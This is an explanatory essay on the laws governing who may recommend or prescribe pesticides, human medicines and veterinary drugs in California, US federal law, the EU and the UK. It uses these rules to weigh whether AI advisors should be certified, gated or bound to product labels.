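# Who may recommend hazardous chemicals, and should AI advisors be licensed to do it?

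## What does it mean to restrict who may recommend a dangerous chemical?

Many countries restrict who may recommend a pesticide, a medicine or a veterinary drug. They may require the advisor to hold a licence, or require a prescription before a pharmacist can hand over the product. They may also require the advisor to have examined the patient or visited the farm, or to stay within the product's label, the regulator-approved text that states permitted uses, doses, intervals and precautions. These rules developed around human advisors, but software now does some of the same work. An AI advisor is a software system that tells a user which substance to use, how much and when. It is usually built on a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to write text of its own. Most AI advisors are not licensed to give this advice.

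Whether existing rules on who may recommend hazardous chemicals should apply to AI advisors depends on what those rules were for, which is easier to see by looking at one product.

### One herbicide and five points of control

Paraquat is among the most widely used weedkillers in the United States. Farmers also spray it on cotton to dry the plants before harvest. One small sip can kill, and there is no antidote. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Paraquat Dichloride*, one or two people a year have died after mistakenly drinking paraquat that someone had illegally poured into a drinks container.

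Before a company can market a pesticide in the United States, it must give the EPA data on the product's health and environmental effects, and the EPA must register it. The agency uses its evaluation to write a label that sets who may use the product, where, how, how much and how often. Unlike most product labels, a pesticide label is legally binding. Any use inconsistent with it breaks federal law, or as the EPA's *Introduction to Pesticide Labels* puts it, "the label is the law". The EPA has tightened the conditions on paraquat since first registering it in 1964. Its 2021 decision prohibits backpack sprayers, caps the rate on alfalfa at one pound of the active ingredient per acre, and keeps people out of treated fields for 48 hours, or seven days when paraquat is used to dry cotton. The label therefore covers much of what a grower might ask an advisor, but not whether to spray at all or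 whether another product would work.

The next restriction is on sale. Paraquat is a restricted-use pesticide, which dealers may sell only to applicators certified by a state to handle such products. EPA rules let other people apply most restricted-use pesticides under a certified applicator's direct supervision, but the agency removed that option for paraquat in 2016, so the certified applicator must do the work. California also checks the buyer's identity by requiring growers to get an operator identification number from the county before buying pesticides for a crop. The county has no power to refuse or revoke the number, so it is not a licence. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Pesticide Use Reporting and Operator Identification Numbers* (2026), a manual for enforcement staff, compares it to a social security number.

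Before anyone sprays a pesticide on a field, somebody usually recommends which product to use, at what rate and on which block. The person who makes that recommendation may be neither the buyer nor the applicator. California regulates that person separately, by licensing agricultural pest control advisers under *CA Food & Agric Code Section 12001*, as republished on the website Public.Law.

The label restricts use through limits on acreage, equipment and re-entry. The states do most of the enforcing. Use is probably the hardest point to police because it happens in a field, often with no inspector nearby.

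Finally, federal law requires private applicators, mostly farmers treating their own crops, to record nine facts about each restricted-use application within 14 days and keep the records for two years. The duty still stands, but the federal programme behind it stopped operating in September 2013 when its funding ended, according to the USDA's *Pesticide Record Keeping*. California goes further and requires growers to report each month's applications to the county by the 10th of the next month. The state has collected these reports since 1990 in a database used by scientists, journalists and lawyers, according to the California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Pesticide Use Reporting*. Neither the federal records nor California's crop reports have to include the name of whoever recommended the product, so anyone trying to trace a bad application back to bad advice would need another source.

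A chemical can be restricted at some of the five points and not at others, as paraquat now shows. California began a reevaluation in November 2024 and demanded new toxicology data. The manufacturers cancelled their state registrations instead, the last of them on August 6, 2026, according to the California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *DPR Announces Voluntary Cancellation of All Pesticide Products Containing Paraquat-Dichloride* (2026). Licensed dealers may sell their remaining stock for up to two years after each product's cancellation, and growers may keep using the products if they follow the label. An advisor asked whether paraquat is still allowed in California would therefore mislead the grower by answering only yes or no.

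### A grower, a patient and a cow

Suppose an almond grower in California finds mites and calls a pest control adviser, who decides that a particular miticide is worth using. Public.Law's *Food and Agricultural Code section 12003* requires the adviser to put this advice in writing, and to sign and date it. The document must state the product and dose, the pest, the crop, the location and acreage, the suggested timing, and a warning of any damage that the adviser should reasonably have foreseen. The grower, the dealer and the applicator each get a copy before the application. These requirements apply even if nobody has bought or sprayed anything yet, and the section doesn't require the grower to follow the advice.

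Blood pressure drugs are restricted differently. Any patient can look up the fact that beta-blockers lower blood pressure, but cannot act on it alone, because a pharmacist may dispense these drugs only on a licensed practitioner's prescription. That fact would be poor advice for a patient who also takes insulin for diabetes. Beta-blockers work against insulin and can hide the warning signs of low blood sugar, so a doctor might well choose another class of drug. A 1959 ruling on the legal website Justia quotes the federal prescription rule in the appeal of two people whom a jury had convicted of selling a drug without a prescription.

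The sick cow is the most instructive of the three cases because the law changed who recommends the drug and almost nothing else. Until 2023, American farmers could buy certain antibiotics for livestock over the counter. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked manufacturers to relabel them as prescription products by June 11, 2023, and FDA (2023) announced the next day that the transition had succeeded. The drugs and their approved uses stayed the same, as the FDA's *GFI #263*, a set of answers for farmers, points out, but farmers now needed a prescription from a veterinarian who knew the herd. The vet generally doesn't have to examine each animal, and other suppliers may fill the prescription, subject to state rules. Stores could sell stock with the old label over the counter until it ran out, so for a while some farmers could still buy the same antibiotics without consulting a vet.

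### Information, recommendation and prescription

General information describes a substance, such as "farmers use paraquat to dry cotton." A recommendation applies the substance to a particular case, such as "spray your cotton on the north field next Thursday, at this rate." People often confuse the two in ordinary speech, but California law distinguishes them. Public.Law's *Food and Agricultural Code section 11411* defines a recommendation as instruction or advice about a particular application on a particular piece of property. The definition excludes a summary that does not specify a use against a named pest, provided the summary does not conflict with the registered label or the state's rules.

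The definition depends on what the advice is about, not on whether the advisor has visited the property. A single conversation with software can therefore move from general information to a recommendation without anyone noticing. If a user asks how a herbicide works, then mentions forty acres of almonds and the weed between the rows, the next answer is about a particular application on a particular property, even though the program has not changed.

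A prescription is a recommendation that legally binds mainly the person who supplies the drug. It is the prescriber's instruction to the dispenser, who may not supply the drug without it, but the patient is free not to take the drug. California's written pest recommendation also goes to the dealer, but section 12003 does not itself require the dealer to have one before making a sale.

An AI advisor that names a prescription-only medicine does not give anyone access to it, because the user still needs a prescription. But many hazardous products, such as garden pesticides and over-the-counter medicines, don't require one, and sometimes the user already has the product, such as half a bottle of antibiotic left in the barn from last winter. In these cases, the recommendation may be the last point at which anyone with knowledge considers the case before the user applies the product to a field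 or gives it to an animal.

### The case for licensing the recommender

People who need advice generally cannot judge it reliably, and experience helps less than one might expect. The FDA tells farmers that an antimicrobial is sometimes unnecessary, and that a different one may sometimes work better than the one they are used to. But when a treated cow recovers, the farmer cannot tell whether the animal would have recovered anyway, so the usual drug seems to have worked. Under a licensing system, someone competent to judge advisers does so before they give advice.

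Hazardous chemicals can harm people other than the user. If they couldn't, one could still argue that adults may take their chances with whatever advisor they like. In its assessment of paraquat, the EPA found potential risks to the workers who mix, load and spray it, to people who enter treated fields afterwards, and to bystanders at the field's edge. Drugs given to farm animals can reach people through milk and meat. The FDA's *The Ins and Outs of Extra-Label Drug Use in Animals* explains that a vet who orders a use not listed on the drug's label must therefore set a substantially longer withdrawal period, the wait before milk or meat may enter the food supply. Bacteria that survive an antibiotic on a farm can also spread to people who have never been near it, which the FDA gave as its reason for the 2023 change. None of these people chose the advisor or agreed to the risk. California's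 *Food and Agricultural Code* lists public health, safe conditions for farm workers and pest control by "competent and responsible licensees" among the purposes of its pesticide law. Harm to outsiders seems the strongest reason for licensing, because making the user better informed does not remove it.

The advisor may also earn money from the sale. *A Modern Tale of the Fox Guarding the Hen House*, a legal article about California, describes a hypothetical pest control adviser who inspects a field, recommends a pesticide, and also sells it. The state's code partly addresses this arrangement. It classifies any business that solicits sales by making recommendations through its agents as a pesticide dealer, and it requires the written recommendation to name the business that the adviser represents. But the adviser in this example is already licensed. An examination can establish that someone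 knows which pesticide kills which mite, but it does not remove the commission. Letting the client buy elsewhere, as a farmer with a vet's prescription often can, addresses the conflict of interest more directly.

### The case against

Economists have long objected that licensing keeps people out of a trade, lets those already in it charge more, and makes the public pay for quality it may not have wanted. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tested this idea on occupations that some American states license and others do not. They found that licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment. They estimated an average loss of 12% of occupational surplus (roughly the combined gain that workers and their customers get from the trade). Workers bore 70% of the loss and consumers 30%.

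Customers valued the licensed service more, but their extra willingness to pay covered only 80% of the rise in price. If licensing adds ten dollars to a bill, the customer gets about eight dollars' worth of improvement and loses the other two. Workers did worse, as the benefits of a licence made up only 60% of what it cost them to get one, according to *The negative value of a job license*, the Minneapolis Fed's account of the study.

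Anyone who proposes a new licence ought to have an answer to this finding, but it does not transfer neatly to hazardous substances. As the Minneapolis Fed notes, the method is of little use for occupations whose licensing doesn't vary between states, such as medicine, which every state licenses. The estimate also covers only workers and consumers, not third parties such as a neighbour exposed to pesticide drift or a hospital patient with a resistant infection. Where most of the harm falls on third parties, a licence could fail Kleiner and Soltas's test and still be worth having.

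AI advisors still strengthen the objection to licensing. One drawback of licensing is that it makes advice scarce, and an AI advisor can answer one more grower at almost no extra cost. Banning AI advisors altogether would keep advice scarce, and some people would go without it rather than pay for a visit from a human advisor.

### Three constraints proposed for AI

Certification means that a regulator approves an advisor after it passes a test of competence or performance, and can later withdraw that approval. It is the closest equivalent to a human licence, except that the advisor is software, which its developer may update soon after it is certified.

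Domain gating limits which substances a system will recommend, to whom, or with whose sign-off. A gated system might explain paraquat to anyone who asks but recommend it only to users who have proved they are certified applicators.

Label-binding lets an advisor recommend only the uses that the current approved label allows. A label-bound system would never suggest a backpack sprayer for paraquat. It also could not recommend some extra-label treatments that a vet may lawfully order for a suffering animal. Nor could it decide from the label alone whether the mites in the almond orchard were worth spraying.

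The constraints can be combined. For example, a regulator might certify only systems that already keep to the label. But none of them addresses the commission, because a certified, gated and label-bound advisor owned by a pesticide seller could still recommend whichever lawful product makes the seller the most money.

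## Who may recommend a pesticide?

California licenses people who recommend pesticides and requires them to pass examinations, take continuing education and register with the county every year. US federal law mainly regulates the product and the person who applies it, and largely lets anyone give advice. European Union law puts advisors in the same certification scheme as sellers and professional users.

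### Who needs California's licence

Under California's *Food and Agricultural Code*, "any person" acts as an agricultural pest control adviser if they offer a recommendation on an "agricultural use" of a pesticide, claim to be an authority on such a use, or solicit sales or services for one. The phrase "any person" leaves open whether the definition covers software.

Agricultural use covers more than farming. The code excludes pesticides packaged for home use, pest control in buildings, industrial and institutional use, and the treatment of animal pests on a vet's written prescription. Most other uses count, including those on golf courses, parks and cemeteries. According to the California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *PUE Program Standards Compendium Volume 1*, a manual for enforcement staff, a landscape architect needs an adviser's licence to specify a weedkiller for a golf course.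 The architect doesn't need one to do the same for the grounds of an office building. Someone who recommends releasing parasitic wasps in a vineyard also needs a licence, although wasps are not a chemical. A shop assistant needs no licence to recommend a home-use weedkiller to a gardener, who is probably less able to judge the advice than a golf course manager.

Growers and their employees may decide what to spray on the grower's own land without a licence. The manual's reasoning is that people do not give advice to themselves, and that the state licenses occupations to protect the public from people who claim skills they lack. This makes sense if the licence exists to protect the grower, but less so if it exists to protect people downwind, who are exposed to the same spray whoever chose it.

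The state treats public bodies more strictly than private ones. A city employee who recommends pesticides for the city's own parks must hold a licence, because the department wants people who make decisions about public land to know pesticide law and good practice. Officials of federal, state and county agriculture departments and University of California staff are exempt from the licence and its examination, as long as they are on official duties and put in writing any advice about a specific application on a specific parcel.

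### Getting the licence and keeping it

Most applicants qualify with a bachelor's degree in agricultural, biological or natural sciences or in pest management. The degree must include 42 semester units of set subjects, with at least a 2.0 grade average:

- 12 units of physical and biological sciences
- 9 of crop health
- 6 of pest management
- 6 of production systems, such as horticulture or animal science
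- 9 of electives from the last three groups

A doctorate in one of the same fields also qualifies. People without a degree can qualify with the 42 units and 24 months of technical work, for example as a field scout. The degree route requires no work experience.

Every applicant then sits an examination on laws, regulations and basic principles, and at least one more in one of seven pest categories, which include weeds, plant diseases, and insects and mites. The pass mark is 70%. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Agricultural Pest Control Adviser License Packet* (2026) lists fees of $180 for the application and $115 for each examination, so an applicant pays at least $410. The examinations are taken on computers at testing centres. They can test whether a candidate knows what a preharvest interval is, but can hardly test whether the candidate would notice that a plant's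 leaves are yellow because of a broken irrigation line and not mites.

After the first renewal, an adviser needs 40 hours of approved courses every two years, at least four of them on pesticide law. Renewal costs $320. Under the regulations in the California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Chapter 3. Pest Control Operations*, advisers earn credit for the hours they attend. Those who fall short must reapply as new applicants and retake the examinations.

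As well as holding a state licence, advisers must register every year in each county before making recommendations there. Public.Law's *Food and Agricultural Code section 12031* requires them to register in person in their home county, but other counties may accept a form by post. County staff check that the licence is valid, copy it, collect any fee and go over local rules. They cannot attach conditions to the registration, but the code lets them refuse, suspend or revoke it.

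In the farming county of Stanislaus, for example, the Agricultural Commissioner's *2026 Pest Control Advisor Registration Regulatory Reminders* (2026) requires advisers to sign that they have read notes on permits, use reports and keeping field crews away from spraying. They must also state whether they have employees or scouts, but they don't take another test. The county gets a name, a mobile number and a signature, which is useful when something goes wrong in a field and it has to find somebody quickly.

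### One recommendation, field by field

The manual lists 20 items that a written recommendation must contain where they apply. The example below groups them into 13 rows. Its farm, adviser, product and figures are fictional.

| What the adviser must state | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Operator and location of the property | Ortega Farms, Block 7, Stanislaus County |
| Crop and total acreage | Almonds, 40 acres |
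| Pest, by its accepted common name | Twospotted spider mite |
| Product and dosage | Miticide X, 24 fluid ounces per acre |
| Concentration and volume of the mix | 24 fluid ounces in 100 gallons of water per acre |
| Timing and conditions | June 17 to 19, early morning, wind below 10 miles per hour |
| Restricted entry interval (how long workers must stay out) | 12 hours |
| Preharvest interval (the wait between spraying and harvest) | 14 days |
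| Warning of possible damage | Melons adjoin the east side and Miticide X is not registered for them; a picking crew starts there on June 20; beehives to the north |
| Criteria for deciding that treatment is needed | Mites on 45% of leaves sampled on June 14, few predators present |
| Exception used, if the product is high in smog-forming compounds | Not applicable |
| Alternatives and mitigation | Adviser certifies having considered them and adopted any that were feasible |
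| Signature, date, address and business represented | L. Chen, June 15, Modesto, Valley Crop Supply |

Part of a recommendation is arithmetic that other people can check. Treating 40 acres at 24 fluid ounces per acre takes 960 fluid ounces, or 7.5 gallons, so a dealer who sees an order for 20 gallons has reason to ask why. The regulations also forbid the dealer from making the sale if the recommendation conflicts with the label.

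The adviser has to write out the preharvest interval in full. The manual rejects "see label" as an entry, presumably because a grower in a hurry won't check the label. For the damage warning, it makes advisers responsible for learning about the land around the site and lists what they should look for: neighbouring crops for which the product isn't registered, fields where crews may be working, hives, water, homes, schools and livestock. Section 12003 of the code does not require a visit, but the adviser needs to have seen the surrounding land or asked someone who has.

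The criteria row probably most deserves an inspector's attention, because it is the only one that records why the adviser thinks the orchard needs spraying. The intervals and maximum dose can come from the label, and the acreage from the grower, but someone has to count mites on leaves to get the 45%.

The certification about alternatives looks weaker. The adviser must certify that they considered other methods, but doesn't have to say what those methods were or why they failed. For pesticides that need a county permit, both adviser and grower must adopt any feasible alternative or mitigation that would substantially reduce environmental harm. Sutter County's *Alternatives Worksheet* quotes this rule and gives applicants a form for working through it.

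### Who gets a copy, and who keeps it

The grower must receive a copy of the recommendation early enough to use it in deciding whether to treat. The dealer and applicator must receive theirs by the time the pesticide is delivered. A grower who accepts the advice can pass the document to a pest control business, where it becomes a work order. The business may raise concerns but may not change the instructions.

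Growers can also write a work order themselves. If they hire a business to apply a pesticide that needs a permit, the order must contain the same information as an adviser's recommendation, but they need no licence to write it. Growers generally do not have to consult an adviser or document how they reached a decision. But a few regulations and some county permits require an adviser's written recommendation, and in those cases the adviser controls access to the pesticide somewhat as a prescriber does.

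Public.Law's *Food and Agricultural Code section 12004* requires advisers to keep each recommendation for one year and give the county commissioner a copy at once if asked. The period is two years for certain products high in smog-forming compounds, which California restricts in the San Joaquin Valley. Dealers must always keep their copies for two years. If there was no recommendation, the dealer's invoice must state that the dealer neither made nor received one.

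These retention periods seem reversed. If a weedkiller lingers in the soil and stunts the next crop 14 months later, the adviser may already have lawfully thrown the recommendation away, leaving the surviving copy with the dealer, who may also be the adviser's employer. Growers' monthly use reports can't be relied on to identify the adviser, because they don't have to name one.

### Federal law: the product and the applicator

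The main federal statute, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), limits who may buy and apply restricted-use pesticides but has no equivalent of the adviser's licence. Under its list of unlawful acts, a manufacturer or dealer who advertises one of these pesticides for sale must state its classification (govinfo).

FIFRA classes certified applicators as private if they use restricted products to grow crops or livestock on land that they or their employers own or rent, and as commercial otherwise. A farmer who sprays a neighbour's field in return for help with the harvest is still a private applicator, but one who is paid money for it is a commercial applicator. Under the definitions in govinfo's *Environmental Pesticide Control*, a certified applicator supervising an uncertified person generally need not be in the field, only "available if and when needed". The revised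 federal rules set a national minimum age and require applicators to recertify at least every five years, according to the EPA.

None of these rules stops an uncertified person from telling a certified applicator which restricted product to use. Federal law relies on the applicator to recognise bad advice and on the label to limit how the applicator may use the product.

Those limits are looser than "follow the label" suggests. Section 2(ee) of FIFRA exempts six kinds of deviation from the ban on use inconsistent with the label. A user may:

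1. apply less than the stated dose or concentration, or apply it less often, unless the label specifically prohibits this;
2. treat a pest that the label doesn't list, as long as the crop, animal or site is listed and the label doesn't confine the product to named pests;
3. use a method of application that the label doesn't prohibit, unless it allows only the methods it names;
4. mix the pesticide with fertiliser, unless the label prohibits it;
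5. follow an experimental permit, an emergency exemption or a registration for a special local need;
6. use it in any other way that the EPA finds consistent with the Act's purposes.

Advisors are most likely to miss the second exception. EPA's *Pesticide Labeling Questions & Answers* gives the example of putting mothballs along a fence to keep cats away. This is illegal because the label permits use only in airtight containers and storage closets. The absence of cats from the label would not by itself make the use illegal. For the same reason, a product registered for apples may not be used on grapes, however similar the pest, to take an example from EPA's *Restricted Use Products (RUP) Report*.

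Suppose the label of the fictional Miticide X lists a rate of 16 to 24 fluid ounces per acre for twospotted mites on almonds, and sets no other limits. Under federal law alone, an advisor could suggest 12 ounces per acre, or suggest using it against a different mite in the same orchard. Thirty ounces per acre would be illegal, and so would any amount on melons, which the label doesn't list.

The EPA states in its answers that anyone may recommend a pesticide use that falls under the first five exceptions, and that neither the recommender nor the user needs a permit. A manufacturer, university or dealer can hand out bulletins at the point of sale or put them online, provided they are accurate and comply with the law. The bulletins don't expire. The agency excludes only antimicrobial products aimed at microbes that cause human disease, for which it does not allow these claims. This may be because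 a hospital surface looks just as clean when a disinfectant fails as when it works.

It is also unlawful to sell a pesticide with claims that differ substantially from those made when the product was registered. This rule applies to distribution and sale, so it restricts a dealer's agronomist much more than an independent one.

### What other states add

States have primary responsibility for enforcing the rules on pesticide use as long as they meet federal conditions, according to *FIFRA Roadmap 2.0* (2025) from AAPCO, the regulators' association. They may also set stricter rules than federal law does, and their rules on pesticide advice differ.

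States differ even in how they treat section 2(ee). Texas must approve a company's recommendation before the company distributes it, according to the Texas Department of Agriculture's *Pesticide Product Special Registrations*. Washington requires no registration or approval, and the Washington State Department of Agriculture's *Section 2(ee) Use Recommendation Fact Sheet* adds that applicators don't need a written bulletin to use the exceptions. A state can also withdraw one of these exceptions. The EPA gives the example of a state that bans applying less than the labelled rate. So advice to use a reduced dose could be lawful in one state and unlawful in another.

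Several states besides California license advisors, often calling them consultants. Arizona licenses agricultural pest control advisors. Washington, Oregon and North Carolina license pest control or pesticide consultants, and Louisiana and Mississippi license agricultural consultants. Oregon's licence is narrower than California's because it centres on advice about restricted-use products. That limit seems sensible if the aim is to prevent poisonings, but it does little to reduce unnecessary spraying with ordinary products.

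Many agronomists also hold the certified crop adviser credential, which the American Society of Agronomy backs. The credential is voluntary at the national level, and California counts it towards only 3 of the 42 units in its education requirement.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Directive 2009/128/EC, on the sustainable use of pesticides, defines an advisor as someone who has acquired adequate knowledge and who advises on pest management and the safe use of pesticides, either professionally or as a commercial service. The definition includes public advisory services, self-employed advisors and commercial agents, so it has no equivalent of California's exemption for university staff. The wording is slightly odd because, read literally, it excludes people who give this advice without adequate knowledge, such as a salesman who knows nothing about pesticides.

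Article 5 gave member states until December 14, 2013 to set up certification systems for professional users, distributors and advisors. A certificate must show sufficient knowledge of listed subjects, including pesticide law, hazards to people and wildlife, signs of poisoning, and integrated pest management, which means trying other controls before chemicals. People may acquire that knowledge through training or in other ways. Each country must have procedures for renewing and withdrawing certificates.

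Under Article 6, distributors must employ enough certified staff, who must be available at the time of sale to give customers adequate information on use, risks and safety. Countries must also restrict sales of professional products to people with certificates.

The directive binds governments, which then write their own laws, and does not itself forbid uncertified people to advise. But Section 9 of the German Plant Protection Act allows only holders of an official certificate of competence to advise on plant protection, and they must take further training every three years. The directive also has no equivalent of California's signed recommendation. A separate EU law, Regulation 1107/2009, requires professional users to record the product, dose, time, area and crop for each application and keep the records for at least three years. Like California's use reports, these records do not include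 the advisor's name.

The UK wrote the directive into its own law through the Plant Protection Products (Sustainable Use) Regulations 2012 and kept those regulations after leaving the EU. The regulations mainly cover the sale and use of professional products. Sellers must have enough certificated staff available, and buyers must make sure that whoever applies the product has a certificate.

For people who sell and advise, the certificate usually comes from BASIS, an independent body that the pesticide industry set up in 1978. Its Certificate in Crop Protection is the standard qualification for British agronomists. Members of its professional register must keep up their training each year to stay on it. An industry's own body is likely to know what makes an agronomist competent, and it can revise a syllabus faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But it has less reason to ask whether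 farmers are buying too much of the product. The 2012 regulations do not compensate for this by requiring agronomists to give growers signed recommendations with reasons.

Some governments have gone further than any of these. Brazil and Quebec require an agronomist's prescription for certain pesticides, and France has tried separating pesticide advice from pesticide sales.

| Place | Who needs a licence or certificate | For what act | What record of the advice |
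|---|---|---|---|
| California | Agricultural pest control advisers | Recommending an agricultural use, claiming authority on one, or soliciting for one | Signed recommendation; adviser keeps it one year, dealer two |
| US federal law | Certified applicators | Using restricted-use pesticides or supervising their use | None |
| Other US states that license advice | Consultants or advisors | Advising, in Oregon mainly on restricted-use products | Varies by state |
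| European Union | Advisors, distributors and professional users | Advising, selling and using, with details left to national law | None required by the directive; users record applications for three years |
| United Kingdom | Sellers' staff and users, with BASIS the usual route for agronomists | Selling and using professional products | None required by the 2012 regulations |

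## Who may prescribe medicines for people and animals?

US pesticide law mostly holds users to the label and lets almost anyone give advice. Under medicine law, by contrast, only a licensed professional may order a prescription drug, but a doctor can depart from much of the label. Vets have less freedom to do so, and almost none when they medicate animal feed.

### How a drug becomes prescription-only

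The U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products* makes a drug prescription-only in two cases. The first is when the drug is unsafe to use without the supervision of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", because of its toxicity, the way people take it or the precautions it needs. The second is when the FDA approves the drug only for use under professional supervision. The packaging of these drugs must carry the symbol "Rx only". Manufacturers may not put the symbol on over-the-counter drugs, even as a precaution.

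The FDA may lift a drug's prescription requirement when it is no longer needed to protect public health, and companies can apply for this switch. In 2023, for example, the agency approved the first over-the-counter naloxone spray, which reverses opioid overdoses. Because buyers will rely on the label instead of a prescriber, the company generally has to show beforehand that ordinary buyers can understand the label and tell whether the drug suits them.

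Patients rely less on the manufacturer's label when a drug is prescribed. The pharmacist who fills the prescription can replace most of that label with one that names the pharmacy and the prescriber and repeats any directions in the prescription. The statute denies this labeling exemption to businesses that dispense drugs "pursuant to diagnosis by mail", so Congress was evidently wary of remote diagnosis long before video calls existed.

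### Who counts as a practitioner

In practice, each state decides which professions may prescribe by setting their scope of practice, meaning the acts that their members may perform. The federal prescription rule does not list these professions. Another provision of the same Act, on the information that manufacturers must send to prescribers, refers to practitioners "licensed by applicable State law" (in the copy kept by TRAC, a research organisation that tracks federal enforcement).

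Doctors may prescribe almost any medicine. Dentists may prescribe for dental conditions, and optometrists may prescribe certain drugs for the eye. A few states let psychologists with extra training prescribe psychiatric drugs. Roughly half the states let nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced clinical training) prescribe independently, while the others require a doctor's supervision or some form of agreement with a doctor. Patients in neighboring states with different rules are presumably much alike, so at least one of those states is probably wrong about how much supervision nurse practitioners need.

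Scope of practice limits the kinds of decision a professional may make but doesn't check individual decisions. Pharmacists do some of this checking. Since the early 1990s, federal law has required states to have pharmacists review prescriptions for patients on Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, before handing over the drug. They look for duplicate treatments, interactions, allergies, wrong doses and conflicts with the patient's other illnesses. Most states have extended the duty to other patients.

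When a doctor prescribes a beta-blocker to a patient on insulin, a pharmacist who sees both drugs on the record can call the doctor and ask whether the choice was deliberate. The pharmacist may refuse to fill the prescription but generally can't substitute a different drug without the doctor's agreement. This second check depends on a complete record. If the patient buys insulin from another pharmacy, the pharmacist may not know about it.

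### Controlled drugs and the in-person rule

Federal law sets more limits on who may prescribe controlled substances, which are drugs that people may misuse or become dependent on. It sorts them into five schedules. Schedule I drugs have no accepted medical use, and doctors cannot ordinarily prescribe them. Schedule II includes oxycodone and stimulants such as Adderall, and the later schedules cover drugs with less potential for abuse. A prescriber needs a registration from the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) as well as a state licence. The statute that OpenJurist reproduces requires pharmacists to have a written prescription for Schedule II drugs, except in emergencies.

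The practitioner must also issue the prescription for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of professional practice. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Thomas W. Moore, Jr* (1975) quotes this rule from the trial of a registered doctor prosecuted over methadone prescriptions. The regulation gives the pharmacist a "corresponding responsibility", so a pharmacist who knowingly fills a sham prescription breaks the law along with the doctor who wrote it.

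In 2008, Congress passed the Ryan Haight Act, which requires at least one in-person medical evaluation before a practitioner prescribes a controlled substance over the internet. Ryan Haight was 18 when he died from an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. He had got it from an online pharmacy on the prescription of a doctor who had never examined him in person, as the DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) recounts. The Act allows seven exceptions for telemedicine, including a special registration that the DEA did not create for 18 years.

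In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the DEA let registered practitioners prescribe controlled drugs remotely to patients they had never met. It then extended this temporary permission four times, the last time through December 31, 2026 (DEA 2025). The agency published its permanent rule on December 2, 2026, effective January 1, 2027.

The rule creates two registrations. Most eligible practitioners can apply for one that covers Schedules III to V, which include the anxiety drug Xanax and buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. The other also covers Schedule II. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) lists the seven qualifying specialties: psychiatry, hospice, palliative care, long-term care, paediatrics, neurology and oncology. Unless exempt, registrants also need a DEA registration for each state where they treat patients, at $55 per state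 every three years. State scope-of-practice rules still apply, so a nurse practitioner could hold the right federal registration but lack state authority to prescribe under it.

Before prescribing, registrants must check state databases of controlled-drug prescriptions. They must search the databases of the patient's state, their own state, any state that shares data with either, and any other state where they have reason to think the patient could fill the prescription. The DEA had proposed a nationwide check but concluded that it was impracticable. Kuntz reports that the agency also abandoned a 50% cap on the share of a registrant's Schedule II prescriptions issued by telemedicine. It dropped a plan to make telemedicine platforms register as well, so the rule holds individual clinicians responsible, although the company that runs the service may decide how many patients they see in an hour.

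The change will be gradual. The DEA expects to open applications by June 15, 2027, and clinicians who apply by August 15 may keep prescribing while they wait for a decision. Pharmacies must start reporting data on these prescriptions in January 2028, but prescribers do not have to report theirs until January 2032.

The in-person requirement can make treatment harder to get for patients who live far from a doctor. Sid Khurana, a psychiatrist in Las Vegas, told Backus (2026), in *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth*, that a patient in rural Nevada might have had to drive six hours to continue treatment if the temporary permission had ended. The requirement is also a crude safeguard, because a doctor who has examined a patient in person once does not need the new registration to prescribe to that patient remotely, however long ago the visit was. But requiring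 an examination makes it harder for one doctor to approve prescriptions for hundreds of strangers a day from a web form, which is closer to what happened to Haight.

None of this applies to ordinary prescription drugs. State law determines whether a doctor may prescribe a beta-blocker, for example, after a video call or even a questionnaire.

### Why doctors may go beyond the label

Propranolol is a beta-blocker approved for conditions including high blood pressure and migraine. Some musicians take it to stop their hands shaking on stage, a use that is not on the label. A doctor may lawfully prescribe it for that use, but the manufacturer's sales representative may not promote it for that.

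The difference comes from what the FDA approves. A company that wants to sell a drug must show that it is safe and effective for particular uses, and the label lists those uses. Approval governs what the company may sell and claim. Congress left the practice of medicine largely to the states, so no general federal rule requires a doctor to follow the label.

There is also a practical case for this freedom. A label changes only when somebody applies to change it, and a company has little reason to pay for a trial of an old drug that its competitors also sell. Trials often leave out children and pregnant women, so their doctors may have no approved dose to follow. If doctors had to follow the label strictly, these patients would sometimes go without treatment. But this argument applies equally to good and bad off-label prescribing. The law does not require the doctor to show that any trial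 supports the new use, or even to tell the patient that the use is off-label, though a state or a hospital may.

Doctors face other controls in place of the label. A patient injured by careless treatment can sue for malpractice, and a state medical board can discipline the doctor. An insurer can stop a doubtful prescription at the pharmacy counter, before it does harm, by refusing to pay for it. Medicare's drug benefit, for example, generally pays only for uses that the FDA has approved or that certain reference works support.

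The limit on manufacturers depends on a drug's intended use. The label must give adequate directions for every use the company intends, and a sales campaign is evidence of that intent. If the company promotes propranolol for stage fright, the drug has a new intended use without approved directions, and the FDA can treat it as misbranded. Without this limit, a company could win approval for one easily proven use, then sell the drug for ten others without ever testing them.

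A drug's manufacturer may know more about it than anyone else and yet be the least free to talk about it. The FDA has tried to reduce this problem. Its January 2025 guidance describes how companies may send doctors truthful scientific information about an unapproved use, such as a journal article, if they disclose that the FDA has not approved the use and explain the limits of the evidence.

### The vet's relationship with the client and the animal

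Federal law restricts animal drugs in almost the same words as human ones. Where a drug is unsafe without professional supervision, a supplier may dispense it only on the order of a licensed vet acting in the course of practice. But vets also need a veterinarian-client-patient relationship, or VCPR. The federal definition is in the eCFR's *Extralabel Drug Use in Animals* (1996), part of the government's online edition of its regulations. It has three elements:

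1. The vet has taken responsibility for medical judgments about the animal, and the client has agreed to follow the vet's instructions.
2. The vet knows enough about the animal to make at least a preliminary diagnosis.
3. The vet is readily available if the treatment fails or causes a bad reaction.

The vet must also have recently seen the animals and know how the client keeps them, from examining them, making timely visits to the premises, or both. The client's promise in the first element is unusual, since neither a patient nor a California grower has to agree to follow advice before receiving it. The definition may include the promise because animals can't report that their owner stopped a treatment early.

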